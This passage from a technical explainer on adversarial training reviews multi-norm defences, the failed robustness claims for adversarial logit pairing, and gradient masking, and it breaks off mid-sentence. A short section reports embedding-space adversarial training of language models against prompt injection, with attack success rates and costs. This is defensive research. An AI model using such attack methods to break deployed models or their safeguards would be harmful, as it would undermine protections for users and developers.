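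A network trained separately on ℓ∞ changes and rotations can still be vulnerable to attacks that combine them. On MNIST, adding a small rotation to a weaker ℓ∞ change lowered such a network's accuracy by another 21 points. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes made much less difference. Tramèr and Boneh had predicted this from their proof that, for a linear classifier, such a mixture is no stronger than the better of the two attacks.

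### Better and faster combinations

Maini and colleagues thought separate attacks were part of the problem, since each one explores only its own ball. Their method, multi steepest descent, runs a single attack that tries an ℓ∞, an ℓ2 and an ℓ1 move from the current image at every step and keeps the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 it reached 47.0% union accuracy, compared with 40.6% for average training and 34.9% for worst-case training. On MNIST it reached 58.4%, and there worst-case training (42.1%) did better than average training (34.9%).

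Croce and Hein found much smaller differences. They started from the ℓ∞-trained network described above and trained it for only three more epochs with each method:

| Further training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 48.1% | 59.8% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 151 |
| Average loss | 84.2% | 43.3% | 68.4% | 46.9% | 40.6% | 479 |
| Worst-case loss | 82.2% | 45.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 42.2% | 466 |
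| Multi steepest descent | 82.2% | 44.9% | 67.1% | 47.2% | 42.6% | 306 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ in alternation | 82.7% | 44.3% | 68.1% | 48.7% | 42.2% | 160 |

Three epochs raised union accuracy from 7.7% to about 42% and lowered accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks by 3 to 5 points. The last row shows their own method, E-AT, which matches the best of the other methods. It takes about as long as single-norm training because it runs one attack at a time and never trains on ℓ2.

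It can leave out ℓ2 because, for a linear classifier, robustness in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls extends to all the points between them. A linear classifier that gives the same answer at two points also gives that answer everywhere on the line between them. At the usual CIFAR-10 limits, the two balls and the points between them contain an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.61, more than the required 0.5. The two balls alone guarantee only about 0.22. Neural networks aren't linear, but the results in the ℓ2 column suggest that the argument holds well enough for them.

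Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, also concentrate on ℓ1 and ℓ∞. They attack each image in both norms and train on the version with the higher loss. They also penalize differences between the network's predictions for the two versions, but only for images it classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. This helps the network keep its ℓ∞ robustness while it learns to resist ℓ1 attacks. Fine-tuning already robust networks gave up to 53.3% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. A smaller CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch reached 44.6% union accuracy and 81.2% clean accuracy.

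Jiang and Singh also tested changes that the training had left out. Accuracy averaged 75.5% on images with common corruptions but only 26.1% against a set of unfamiliar attacks, where an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. The robustness gained by training on several norms therefore carries over only partly to unfamiliar attacks. *S2O* (March 2026) added a term based on the statistics of the network's weights to Jiang and Singh's method and reported a new best union accuracy for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

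### Language models

The same objective is harder to apply to language models. Text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attack can't change one by 3% as it can a pixel. Searching for harmful wording at every training step also takes a lot of computation. But the model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and gradient steps can change those numbers slightly. Developers can therefore run a PGD-like attack on the embeddings and train the model to behave well despite it. Some methods instead perturb the hidden activations, the numbers the model's inner layers compute.

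Real attackers usually send text, so it isn't obvious why training on perturbed embeddings should help. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, proved that for linear transformers on regression tasks, training on larger embedding perturbations lowers an upper bound on their error under token-based attacks. This setting is far simpler than that of a working language model.

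Reports from 2026 differ on how much this training reduces ordinary performance. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that gives more weight to the examples on which attacks are most effective. The paper reports substantially fewer successful attacks than with earlier embedding methods, and a similar loss of usefulness.

*SecPO* (October 2026) reports less favourable results for embedding training as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model is processing. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising the number of attack steps in training from five to ten lowered the attack success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%. But the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 45.2% to 25.9%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 83.0% to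 69.7%. Training on fixed text examples, with no embedding attack, gave a lower attack success rate of 1.8%. None of the six embedding configurations improved on that, but all six used the same model and underlying training method.

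## Adversarial logit pairing: the claims and the re-tests

Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow introduced adversarial logit pairing (ALP) in March 2018 to improve adversarial training on ImageNet, where the one-step training that Kurakin and Goodfellow had tried earlier gave almost no protection against multi-step attacks. By October, other researchers had attacked two of the released ALP models with longer runs of PGD, and neither kept more than 4% accuracy. Networks trained on one kind of change to an image often fail on other kinds, but these attacks used the same kind and size of change that ALP's training had covered.

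### Three penalties on the logits

ALP starts from mixed training, in which half of each batch consists of clean images and the other half of their adversarial versions. A batch might contain a photograph of a cat and an altered copy that the network takes for a dog, both with the label "cat". Nothing in the ordinary loss tells the network that one image came from the other. ALP adds this information as a penalty on the difference between their logits:

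½ L(x, y) + ½ L(x_adv, y) + λ · D( z(x), z(x_adv) )

Here z is the logits, λ is the weight of the penalty, and D is a measure of distance, such as the sum of the squared differences. Suppose a network gives a clean image logits of 4, 1 and 0, where the first class is the true one, and an attack changes them to 1, 3 and 0. The cross-entropy is 0.07 on the clean image and 2.17 on the attacked one, and the squared differences add up to 9 + 4 + 0 = 13. If training then moved the attacked image's logits to 5, 0 and 0, its cross-entropy would fall to 0.01, but D would still be 2. The penalty is therefore lowest when both images have the same logits, even where different ones would classify the attacked image more confidently.

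The developers hypothesized that this would make the network rely on features the two images share, such as the position of a cat's ears, and ignore those the attack had changed. They had also tried penalties on the KL divergence between the predicted probabilities, similar to the one in TRADES, but ALP did better on MNIST. Adding the same constant to all of one image's logits can change the ALP penalty but not the KL divergence. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, so the KL divergence between them is zero, while the squared differences add up to 300.

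ALP needs adversarial examples at every update. The developers also proposed two much cheaper methods that need none. Clean logit pairing (CLP) applies the penalty to two clean images chosen at random:

L(x, y) + λ · D( z(x), z(x′) )

The pair may be a frog and a truck, which need different logits if the network is to tell them apart. The penalty therefore can't reach zero on a useful network, but it does discourage large differences between the logits of different images. Logit squeezing drops the pairs and penalises the size of the logits directly. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, write its loss for a batch as

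Σ L(x, y) + β · ‖Z‖

where ‖Z‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared logits in the batch. For a batch of two images with logits of (4, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 1), it is √27, or about 5.2.

Both CLP and squeezing also add Gaussian noise to the training images. On MNIST, the noise alone raised accuracy under PGD from nearly zero to about 25%.

### The results from March 2018

The main ImageNet test used targeted PGD attacks with a random target class, perturbations of up to 16/255 and at most 10 steps. Inception v3's accuracy under these attacks was 3.9% after mixed training and 27.9% when ALP was added. A 101-layer residual network (ResNet-101) with ALP reached 30.2%. ALP lowered clean accuracy slightly, to 72%.

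*Adversarial Logit Pairing* mainly compared its 27.9% accuracy under attack with 1.5%, the best earlier result, which came from Kurakin's previous work. The increase from 3.9% with PGD training alone to 27.9% with ALP added is the better measure of ALP's contribution, because both networks were trained on PGD examples. The 3.9% result also made PGD training alone look nearly useless on ImageNet.

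These figures come from targeted attacks, which are a weaker test than untargeted ones. An image counts as correct if the network still gives its true class. The perturbation limit of 16/255 is four times the one RobustBench uses for ImageNet, so the figures aren't comparable with that leaderboard's.

ALP's accuracy was about 47% in a black-box test, which used adversarial examples built on other networks. The developers also used ALP-trained networks to build examples against ensemble adversarial training, then the best black-box defence on ImageNet. These examples reduced that defence's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%, about the same as ALP's.

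The results for the cheap methods were perhaps more surprising, since they came close to adversarial training without any attack during training:

| Dataset | Training | Clean | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mixed clean and PGD | 98.8% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 99.0% | 86.4% | 96.8% |
| SVHN | Mixed clean and PGD | 96.9% | 44.4% | 55.4% |
| SVHN | CLP | 95.5% | 39.1% | 55.8% |

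Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow acknowledged that they had no proof of robustness and that someone might develop a successful attack. An existing attack later succeeded just by running for longer.

### One hundred steps, then a thousand

In July 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested a model that the developers had released with their code, and reported the results in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They first raised the number of PGD steps in the developers' own evaluation program from 20 to 100, which lowered accuracy substantially. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps with the same perturbation limit of 16/255.

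Under targeted attacks, the model classified 0.6% of the images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen class for 98.6%. Untargeted attacks lowered its accuracy to 0.1%. An ordinarily trained network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this limit, but the attack needed fewer steps to succeed, so ALP had made adversarial examples slower to find without removing them.

Engstrom and colleagues also objected to ALP's training objective, which, unlike the min-max objective, has a separate term for the loss on clean images. They considered this a fundamental change, because a network can lower the clean loss without becoming any more robust.

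Their other objection concerned the use of targeted attacks in training. For a randomly chosen wrong class t, such an attack looks for the change that minimises

L(θ, x + δ, t)

and does not maximise the loss for the true class. The image it finds may be far from the worst one in the ball. If the target for a photograph of a terrier is "aeroplane", for example, the attack pulls the image towards aeroplanes, although a much smaller change might turn the terrier into another breed. The developers had cited earlier advice to evaluate attacks on ImageNet with target classes. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this advice applied to measuring how strong an attack is, and did not extend to training or to showing that a defence is secure.

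### Which model had failed

The developers accepted the result in private correspondence with Engstrom and colleagues, but said their own published figures came from different, unreleased models. In the November 2018 version of their note, Engstrom and colleagues still describe the developers as investigating those models.

The released model did differ from the published ones. It was a 50-layer network for ImageNet pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels, while the published 27.9% came from Inception v3. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, pointed out a more important difference in training. The released model had learned from the ordinary loss on clean images plus the pairing penalty:

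L(x, y) + λ · D( z(x), z(x_adv) )

The attacked images affected this network only through the penalty. Its loss had no term for classifying them correctly, whereas the developers mainly recommended adding ALP to mixed training, which includes such a term. Engstrom and colleagues had refuted the robustness of the released model, but a model trained as recommended might have done better. Testing that meant training new models.

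### Tests on three datasets

Mosbach and colleagues trained networks with all three penalties on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They also tested another released ALP model, which its developers had fine-tuned for Tiny ImageNet. They first varied PGD's step size and number of steps to find settings that made the attack stronger, then ran it from many random starts.

On MNIST, with ε at 0.3 of the pixel range, the default attack took 40 steps of 0.01 and the stronger one 200 steps of about 0.2. On the other datasets, with ε at 16/255, the default was 10 steps of 2/255 and the stronger attack took 400 steps of 4/255. The last column gives the accuracy left by 10,000 runs on MNIST and 100 runs elsewhere:

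| Dataset | Model | Default attack, one run | Stronger attack, one run | Stronger attack, many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CLP | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CLP | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CLP | 12.2% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Logit squeezing | 12.8% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
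| Tiny ImageNet | Released ALP model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |

On Tiny ImageNet, an undefended network kept 0.4% accuracy under the strongest of these attacks, so CLP and squeezing had added almost nothing. On MNIST, a network trained only on adversarial images lost much less accuracy, falling from 95.2% under the default attack to 88.0% under the strongest.

Step size and restarts both mattered. For the MNIST squeezing network, the better attack settings lowered accuracy under attack by 31.6 percentage points in a single run, and the restarts lowered it by another 34.0. Few developers would have tested their own defence that thoroughly, since 10,000 runs of 200 steps require two million gradient computations for an image that no run causes the network to misclassify.

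The developers never released their CLP or squeezing models, so Mosbach and colleagues had to train their own. Their squeezing network reached 70.6% accuracy on MNIST under the default attack, compared with the published 86.4%. The original may have been better trained, but the same collapse occurred on three datasets, and a high score under the default attack turned out to be poor evidence of robustness for either network.

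*Square Attack* (2019) found most of the same weaknesses with far less computation. Its gradient-free attack, which changes square patches of the image, is now part of AutoAttack. On the models Mosbach and colleagues had trained, a single run of at most 20,000 queries per image reduced MNIST accuracy to 6.1% for CLP and to 2.6% for squeezing, which is lower than PGD had reached for squeezing with 10,000 runs. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced accuracy to 0.2% for CLP and 7.2% for squeezing. PGD with many restarts had reduced the squeezing figure further, to 1.7%.

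Avoiding the network's own gradients wasn't enough to break the defence. Mosbach and colleagues had also tried SPSA, which estimates a gradient from the model's outputs at random nearby points, and the MNIST squeezing network still kept 54.1% accuracy. *Square Attack* confirms that the adversarial examples exist, but it isn't an independent replication because it shares authors with their study and used the same networks.

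### Squeezing with more noise

Shafahi, who also led the work on free adversarial training, made a new case for squeezing in 2019. If the logits change linearly across the ball, the smallest ℓ∞ change that makes wrong class i overtake the true class y has a size of about

(z_y − z_i) / Σ | ∇_x z_y − ∇_x z_i |

where the sum runs over all pixel values. If the gap between the logits is 8 and the sum is 200, an attacker needs a change of 0.04 of the pixel range, or about 10/255. A network can become more robust by widening the gap or by making the gradients of the two logits smaller or more alike.

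Shafahi and colleagues found that an adversarially trained MNIST network had smaller logit gaps than an ordinary one, but that the difference between its gradients had shrunk much more. They therefore asked whether squeezing the logits would shrink the gradients as well. Squeezing wouldn't necessarily make the attack harder. If it only divided every logit by four, the gap would fall to 2 and the sum to 50, and the attacker would still need a perturbation of 10/255.

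Squeezing alone did badly in their tests. One MNIST network trained with it had 64.1% clean accuracy and 0% under PGD. Adding Gaussian noise during training, with the same penalty, raised clean accuracy to 97.2% and PGD accuracy to 76.1%. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with noise and either squeezing or label smoothing, which replaces the certain label with a less confident one, reached about 50% accuracy under white-box iterative attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training.

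Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST results come from PGD with 40 steps. Mosbach and colleagues' squeezing network, which was also trained with Gaussian noise, scored 70.6% under the same number of steps before falling to 5.0% under a stronger attack. Shafahi and colleagues' accuracy stayed nearly the same (76.3%) when the attack used the margin loss, but changing the loss doesn't replace larger steps and thousands of restarts. Their higher figures are therefore weak evidence that heavier squeezing repairs the method.

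### What ALP adds to other training

The tests of ALP itself gave a less uniform result. Mosbach and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether the loss included the ALP penalty. These are their accuracies on clean images and under the strongest attack. "Clean images only" means that any attacked images enter through the penalty alone, as in the released models. On Tiny ImageNet, the training attack aimed for the class that the network considered least likely:

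| Dataset | Loss on | Clean, without ALP | Clean, with ALP | Attacked, without ALP | Attacked, with ALP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean images only | 99.2% | 98.5% | 0.0% | 88.9% |
| MNIST | Mixed images | 99.1% | 98.3% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | Adversarial images only | 98.9% | 98.4% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean images only | 83.0% | 71.5% | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mixed images | 73.8% | 70.4% | 7.3% | 10.5% |
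| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial images only | 65.7% | 65.7% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Clean images only | 53.0% | 53.5% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Mixed images | 46.3% | 45.2% | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial images only | 41.2% | 37.0% | 16.3% | 16.5% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are much lower than others in the literature because the limit was twice the usual one and the network had only 20 layers.

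On MNIST, the form of ALP that Engstrom and colleagues had tested on ImageNet was as robust as adversarial training. It had the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but failed again on Tiny ImageNet. Minimising the loss on clean images therefore doesn't always ruin the defence. On the two easier datasets, the logit-pairing penalty was enough to transfer the right answer from the clean image to the attacked one.

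ALP improved mixed training on every dataset, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. The gain on CIFAR-10, 32 of the 1,000 test images, is probably too large to be due to the choice of test images. ALP did not reliably help networks trained only on adversarial images. On Tiny ImageNet, they gained 0.2 points, or two images, and lost 4.2 points of clean accuracy.

Mosbach and colleagues doubted whether even the larger gains were real, since a penalty that makes the attack less effective would produce the same pattern. Two of their results support this doubt. On MNIST, when both networks were trained only on adversarial images, the one with ALP was 1.1 points ahead after a single run of the stronger attack but 2.3 points behind after 10,000 runs. On CIFAR-10, a lead of 0.5 points became a deficit of 0.3, although that difference is small enough to be due to chance. With mixed training, ALP stayed ahead after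 all the runs, so that gain may be real.

The Tiny ImageNet tests also bear on the objection to targeted training attacks. When Mosbach and colleagues switched mixed training to untargeted attacks, robust accuracy under random-target attacks rose from 9.4% to 17.9% without ALP and from 13.5% to 20.1% with it. They took this as confirmation that untargeted training is better. The 20.1% network was the most robust in the comparison, but ALP had lowered its clean accuracy from 54.7% to 37.4%. Untargeted attacks helped only when the loss included clean images. In training on adversarial images alone, they reduced robust accuracy from 16.3% to 12.5% and clean accuracy from 41.2% to 19.6%.

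### ImageNet without clean images

The results from these networks did not address the developers' original claim that PGD training hardly worked on full ImageNet and that ALP greatly improved it. In December 2018, Xie, Wu and colleagues showed in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* that PGD training could work there without ALP. They trained only on adversarial images, which they made with 30 steps of targeted PGD at 16/255. Training on 128 GPUs took about 38 hours for a ResNet-101 and 52 hours for a ResNet-152.

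Under a 10-step attack, the two networks had 49.7% and 52.5% accuracy, compared with the published 27.9% for ALP. Xie and colleagues described this as a comparison between whole systems, because the networks and the code also differed. They then added denoising blocks, which are layers that average features across the image to suppress the disturbance an attack causes. With these blocks, the larger network had 55.7% accuracy under a 10-step attack and 42.6% under a 2,000-step attack.

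This result largely disposes of the idea that PGD training can't handle ImageNet, but it leaves open why the mixed training of Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow had scored only 3.9%. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, compared the methods on a ResNet-152 with the same code, training attack and schedule. They measured accuracy under targeted PGD with 2,000 steps (PGD-2000) at 16/255:

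| Training | Accuracy under PGD-2000 |
|---|---|
| Mixed clean and adversarial images | 20.9% |
| Mixed images with ALP | 23.0% |
| Adversarial images only | 39.2% |

ALP added 2.1 points to mixed training, while leaving out the clean images added 18.3. The networks trained with clean images were still losing accuracy as the attack grew longer, so their true robustness was probably lower than measured. Only the accuracy of the network trained solely on adversarial images had levelled off.

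These networks were also trained on targeted attacks. Since one of them kept 39.2% accuracy against a 2,000-step attack, targeted training can't by itself explain why the released ALP model failed almost completely against targeted attacks. The objection remains relevant to untargeted attacks, which Xie and Yuille didn't include in these tests.

### The strength of the training attack

A robust accuracy of 23.0% for ALP was far above the 0.6% that Engstrom and colleagues had found. Xie and Yuille traced the difference by returning to ALP's published settings and changing them one at a time. Their starting model, a ResNet-101 trained against a 10-step attack, had 38.1% accuracy under PGD-10 and 2.1% under PGD-2000.

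This was the closest test of the published claim. The network was trained with the recommended recipe of mixed images and ALP, so the developers' reply about the released model doesn't apply to it. Under the short attack, it was more accurate than the ResNet-101 in the original results, which scored 30.2%, although the attacks weren't identical. It lost nearly all of that accuracy when the attack ran longer.

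Accuracy under PGD-2000 stayed between 0.7% and 3.3% despite changes to the optimiser, the learning rate, the starting points of the training attack, the number of GPUs and the size of the network. It then rose from 3.3% to 23.0% when Xie and Yuille increased the training attack from 10 steps to 30.

This improvement barely showed in the short test. Under PGD-10, the network trained with 10 steps had 47.3% accuracy and the one trained with 30 steps had 48.8%. A developer with only these two figures would have thought the networks about equally robust and might have chosen the one trained with a third as many attack steps.

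For the networks trained only on adversarial images, the number of attack steps used in training mattered much less. Reducing the steps from 30 to 10 lowered accuracy under PGD-2000 from 39.2% to 36.8%. The original developers could probably have trained a robust ImageNet network with their own 10-step attack if they had left out the clean images.

### Batch normalisation

Xie and Yuille blamed batch normalisation for the damage done by clean images. Many image networks contain layers of this kind, which make training faster and more stable. For each feature, the layer computes the mean μ and the variance σ² over the images in the batch and rescales every value a to

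(a − μ) / σ

It then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time, when images may arrive individually, the layer uses averages of μ and σ² that it collected during training.

These statistics suit neither group well if clean and attacked images produce different values. Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, but a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 on attacked ones. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.66. After normalisation, the clean images have a mean of −0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.60, while the attacked images have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 1.21. The rest of the network therefore receives two sets of inputs on different scales. Xie and Yuille found larger means and variances for attacked images in the features they sampled.

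To test the explanation, they kept the mixed training but gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers, with all other weights shared. In another version, they used group normalisation, which computes the statistics from groups of features within a single image and so never combines clean and attacked images. These are the results with 30-step training attacks. For the networks with separate layers, both columns use the layers for attacked images:

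| Training | Normalisation | Clean | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images only | Batch | 62.3% | 39.2% |
| Mixed | Batch, separate layers | 64.4% | 38.3% |
| Mixed with ALP | Batch, separate layers | 65.9% | 35.3% |
| Mixed | Group | 67.5% | 39.0% |

Mixed training is almost as robust as training on adversarial images alone when clean and adversarial images don't share normalisation statistics, so including clean images in the loss did not by itself cause mixed training's weaker robustness. Group normalisation gives the best combination, with 5.2 points more clean accuracy than adversarial-only training and nearly the same robustness.

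If a network has separate layers for clean and attacked images, using the clean-image layers raises its clean accuracy to 79.3%, or 78.4% with ALP. An ordinary network reaches 78.9%. No real system could combine this clean accuracy with the robust accuracy in the table, because someone would have to know beforehand whether each image had been attacked.

The weights outside the normalisation layers seem able to handle both clean and adversarial images. Xie and Yuille took a network trained only on adversarial images, then adjusted just its normalisation layers using clean images, which raised its clean accuracy from 62.3% to 73%. When they made the same adjustment to an ordinary network using adversarial images, its accuracy under PGD-2000 was 0%. Adversarial training therefore has to shape the filters themselves, because adjusting the normalisation afterwards does not make an ordinary network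 robust.

The problem was also less general than it first appeared. At a limit of 8/255, mixed training with ordinary batch normalisation produced ImageNet networks that withstood long attacks. Xie and Yuille suggest that clean and attacked images are similar enough at this limit to share batch normalisation statistics. This might also explain why mixed training held up better in Mosbach and colleagues' tests on smaller datasets.

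Even in adversarial-only training, batch normalisation reduced robustness, because the variance in a training batch didn't always match the stored average used at test time. Using the stored averages during the last 10 epochs of training raised robust accuracy from 39.2% to 42.2%. Increasing the network's depth from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robustness, but only 0.5 points to the clean accuracy of ordinary networks. Kurakin and colleagues had suspected in 2016 that their ImageNet networks were too small for multi-step training. In Xie and Yuille's experiments, size did matter, but far less than how training handled the clean images.

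### The gain still in dispute

The claim that ALP gave ImageNet networks 27.9% accuracy under white-box PGD attacks at 16/255 holds only for attacks with few steps. The published models never became available for testing, but the re-implementation with the published settings kept 2.1% accuracy under longer attacks. In the forms that Mosbach and colleagues tested, CLP and squeezing could not replace adversarial training, though they had seemed able to do so with less computation. None of the re-tests repeated the black-box experiments, so the finding that adversarial examples built on ALP-trained networks transfer well to another defence still stands, and it doesn't depend on ALP being robust.

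A small gain over other adversarial training may remain, but its size and even its direction change with the details. Xie and Yuille trained their ImageNet networks with different numbers of attack steps, and these are the accuracies under PGD-2000:

| Training | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images only | 35.9% | 36.8% | 38.2% | 39.2% |
| Mixed | 0.0% | 3.2% | 13.6% | 20.9% |
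| Mixed with ALP | 0.3% | 3.3% | 19.2% | 23.0% |
| Mixed, separate normalisation | 31.2% | 32.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |
| Mixed with ALP, separate normalisation | 32.9% | 33.9% | 35.8% | 35.3% |

With separate normalisation, ALP is ahead by 1.1 to 1.7 points when training uses 20 steps or fewer, and behind by 3.0 points at 30 steps. Xie and Yuille give one figure for each setting, so part of this pattern may be variation between training runs. In every column, training on adversarial images alone does better than any version with ALP.

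ALP may mainly change the balance between clean and attacked images. In mixed training, the clean loss makes up half of the total, and the penalty gives the attacked images more influence. This would fit Mosbach and colleagues' results, in which ALP made mixed training more robust but lowered clean accuracy, and did little for training that already used only attacked images. It fits less well with the separate-normalisation result at 30 steps, where ALP raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points and lowered robustness. If this explanation is right, a developer could get much the same effect by changing the proportion of attacked images in each batch, without comparing logits.

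## How a penalty can defeat the attack without making the model robust

Against Xie and Yuille's re-implementation of ALP, 2,000 steps of PGD found adversarial examples for nearly all the images that had survived 10 steps. The examples existed, but the first 10 gradient steps hadn't led to them. Researchers call this gradient masking, which *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines as the local gradient not usefully pointing towards the nearest adversarial examples.

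Masking can slow an attack, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that a slower attack is not a sign of robustness. If finding an adversarial example takes one second on one network and ten on another, the extra time does not make the second network more robust.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at a machine-learning conference in 2018, whose developers claimed robustness to white-box attacks but offered no proofs. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Athalye and colleagues found that the design of these seven defences itself spoiled the gradient. They call this "obfuscated gradients", to distinguish it from masking that a network learns during training, and describe three kinds.

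Shattered gradients come from operations with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row stays the same until the value crosses a threshold, then changes abruptly. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute the gradient. Their attack lowered the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training from a reported 80% to 30% on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of about 8/255. A network trained with PGD but without the encoding was 47% accurate under attack. The encoding had made adversarial training less effective, because the attack used in training was too weak.

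Stochastic gradients come from random choices at test time. One defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet photograph, so a gradient computed for one random choice was a poor guide to the next. An attack that averaged the gradient over many choices lowered accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%.

Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence runs many computations in a row. PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean an image before classifying it, and the gradient can shrink towards zero as it passes back through those computations. An attack using an approximate gradient lowered PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a claimed 46% to 9%.

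PGD training was one of the two defences that did not depend on masking. Athalye and colleagues' attacks fooled the network on no more images than Mądry and colleagues had reported. Mądry and colleagues had also carried out all the checks for masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, credit PGD training's success to the random start of the training attack. They argue that if the attack always starts from the original image, a network can easily become robust only at the training images.

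Cascade adversarial training, the other defense whose claimed robustness Athalye and colleagues could not reduce, includes a term that keeps the logits of clean and attacked images close together, much like ALP. But it claimed only about 15% accuracy at roughly 4/255, where PGD training keeps over 70%. So pairing logits can leave the gradient unmasked without making a network very robust.

### Gradients that round to zero

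ALP has no thresholds or random choices at test time, so any masking must come from what the network learns. One possibility is that the network becomes too confident. In a network with two classes, let m be the margin, the logit of the true class y minus the logit of the wrong class i. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

∇_x L = (∇_x z_i − ∇_x z_y) / (1 + e^m)

At a margin of 20, the loss gradient is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ times the difference between the logit gradients. PGD can still use the signs of a gradient this small, unless it rounds to zero.

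The gradient vanishes in two stages as the margin grows. Just below 1, 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a true-class probability p_y of 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ rounds to exactly 1. The true class's part of the gradient is proportional to 1 − p_y, so it becomes zero. The wrong class's part is proportional to that class's probability, and 32-bit numbers can still represent 2 × 10⁻⁹. This part disappears only at a margin of slightly over 100, or earlier if the calculation uses lower precision.

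Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found complete erasure of the gradient in networks with no defence. They trained the networks to tell marked from unmarked bubbles on ballot papers, a task so easy that accuracy was close to 100%. They then attacked 500 images of each kind with PGD. For a 20-layer residual network, the first gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 images.

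In a smaller network, the gradient was zero on all 500 marked bubbles, where the wrong class had a probability of 0. On unmarked bubbles, none of the first gradients was zero, even though the wrong class had an average probability of only about 10⁻²¹. Mahmood and colleagues restored the attack by adapting the difference of logits ratio to two classes.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on the CIFAR-10 network described earlier that did far better against PGD when the attack used cross-entropy than when it used the margin loss. They divided all its logits by the same constant, which doesn't change its predictions. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD achieved very little. After the division, the same attack was much more effective.

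Logit squeezing penalises large logits, so excessive confidence is unlikely to explain its failure. ALP also tends to shrink logits. In Summers and Dinneen's tests on CIFAR-10, the variance of the logits was 8.31 after PGD training and 4.02 after training with ALP.

### A loss with many peaks

A gradient can also be large and still lead the attack to the wrong place. Consider again a single pixel value that an attacker can shift by up to 8/255 in either direction. Suppose the margin loss, which is positive when the network is wrong, depends on the shift δ as follows:

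M(δ) = −1 + 0.15δ

PGD moves steadily to δ = 8, where M is 0.2 and the network makes a mistake. Now add a small ripple:

M(δ) = −1 + 0.15δ + 0.1 sin(4δ)

The network is still wrong at δ = 8, where M is 0.26. But a PGD attack that starts at 0 with a step size of 2 moves to 2 and then to 4, where the negative slope sends it back to 2. It keeps alternating between these two points and fails, because M is −0.60 at 2 and −0.43 at 4. The ripple changes M by at most 0.1, but its slope can be as large as 0.4, more than twice the slope of the underlying trend.

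Mosbach and colleagues saw surfaces of this kind when they plotted the loss around test images in two random directions. Networks trained with CLP or logit squeezing had many local maxima near some images. The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence also produced a loss surface that its evaluators described in 2024 as "extremely 'spiky'". Random preprocessing caused part of the spikiness, but a significant obstacle to the attack remained after the evaluators fixed the random choices.

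An irregular loss surface doesn't prove that a network lacks robustness. Mosbach and colleagues trained an ALP network with a loss on clean images. Around several MNIST images, its loss surface had a local maximum at the image itself, which is a bad starting point for an attack, but the network kept 88.9% accuracy after 10,000 runs of PGD.

### How many restarts are enough

If a surface has many peaks, the result of each PGD run depends on where it starts. Let q be the share of random starts that lead to an adversarial example. The chance that at least one of n independent runs succeeds is

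1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose every image in a test set has an adversarial example, but only one start in 1,000 leads to it. The network's true robust accuracy is zero, but a test would be expected to give these results:

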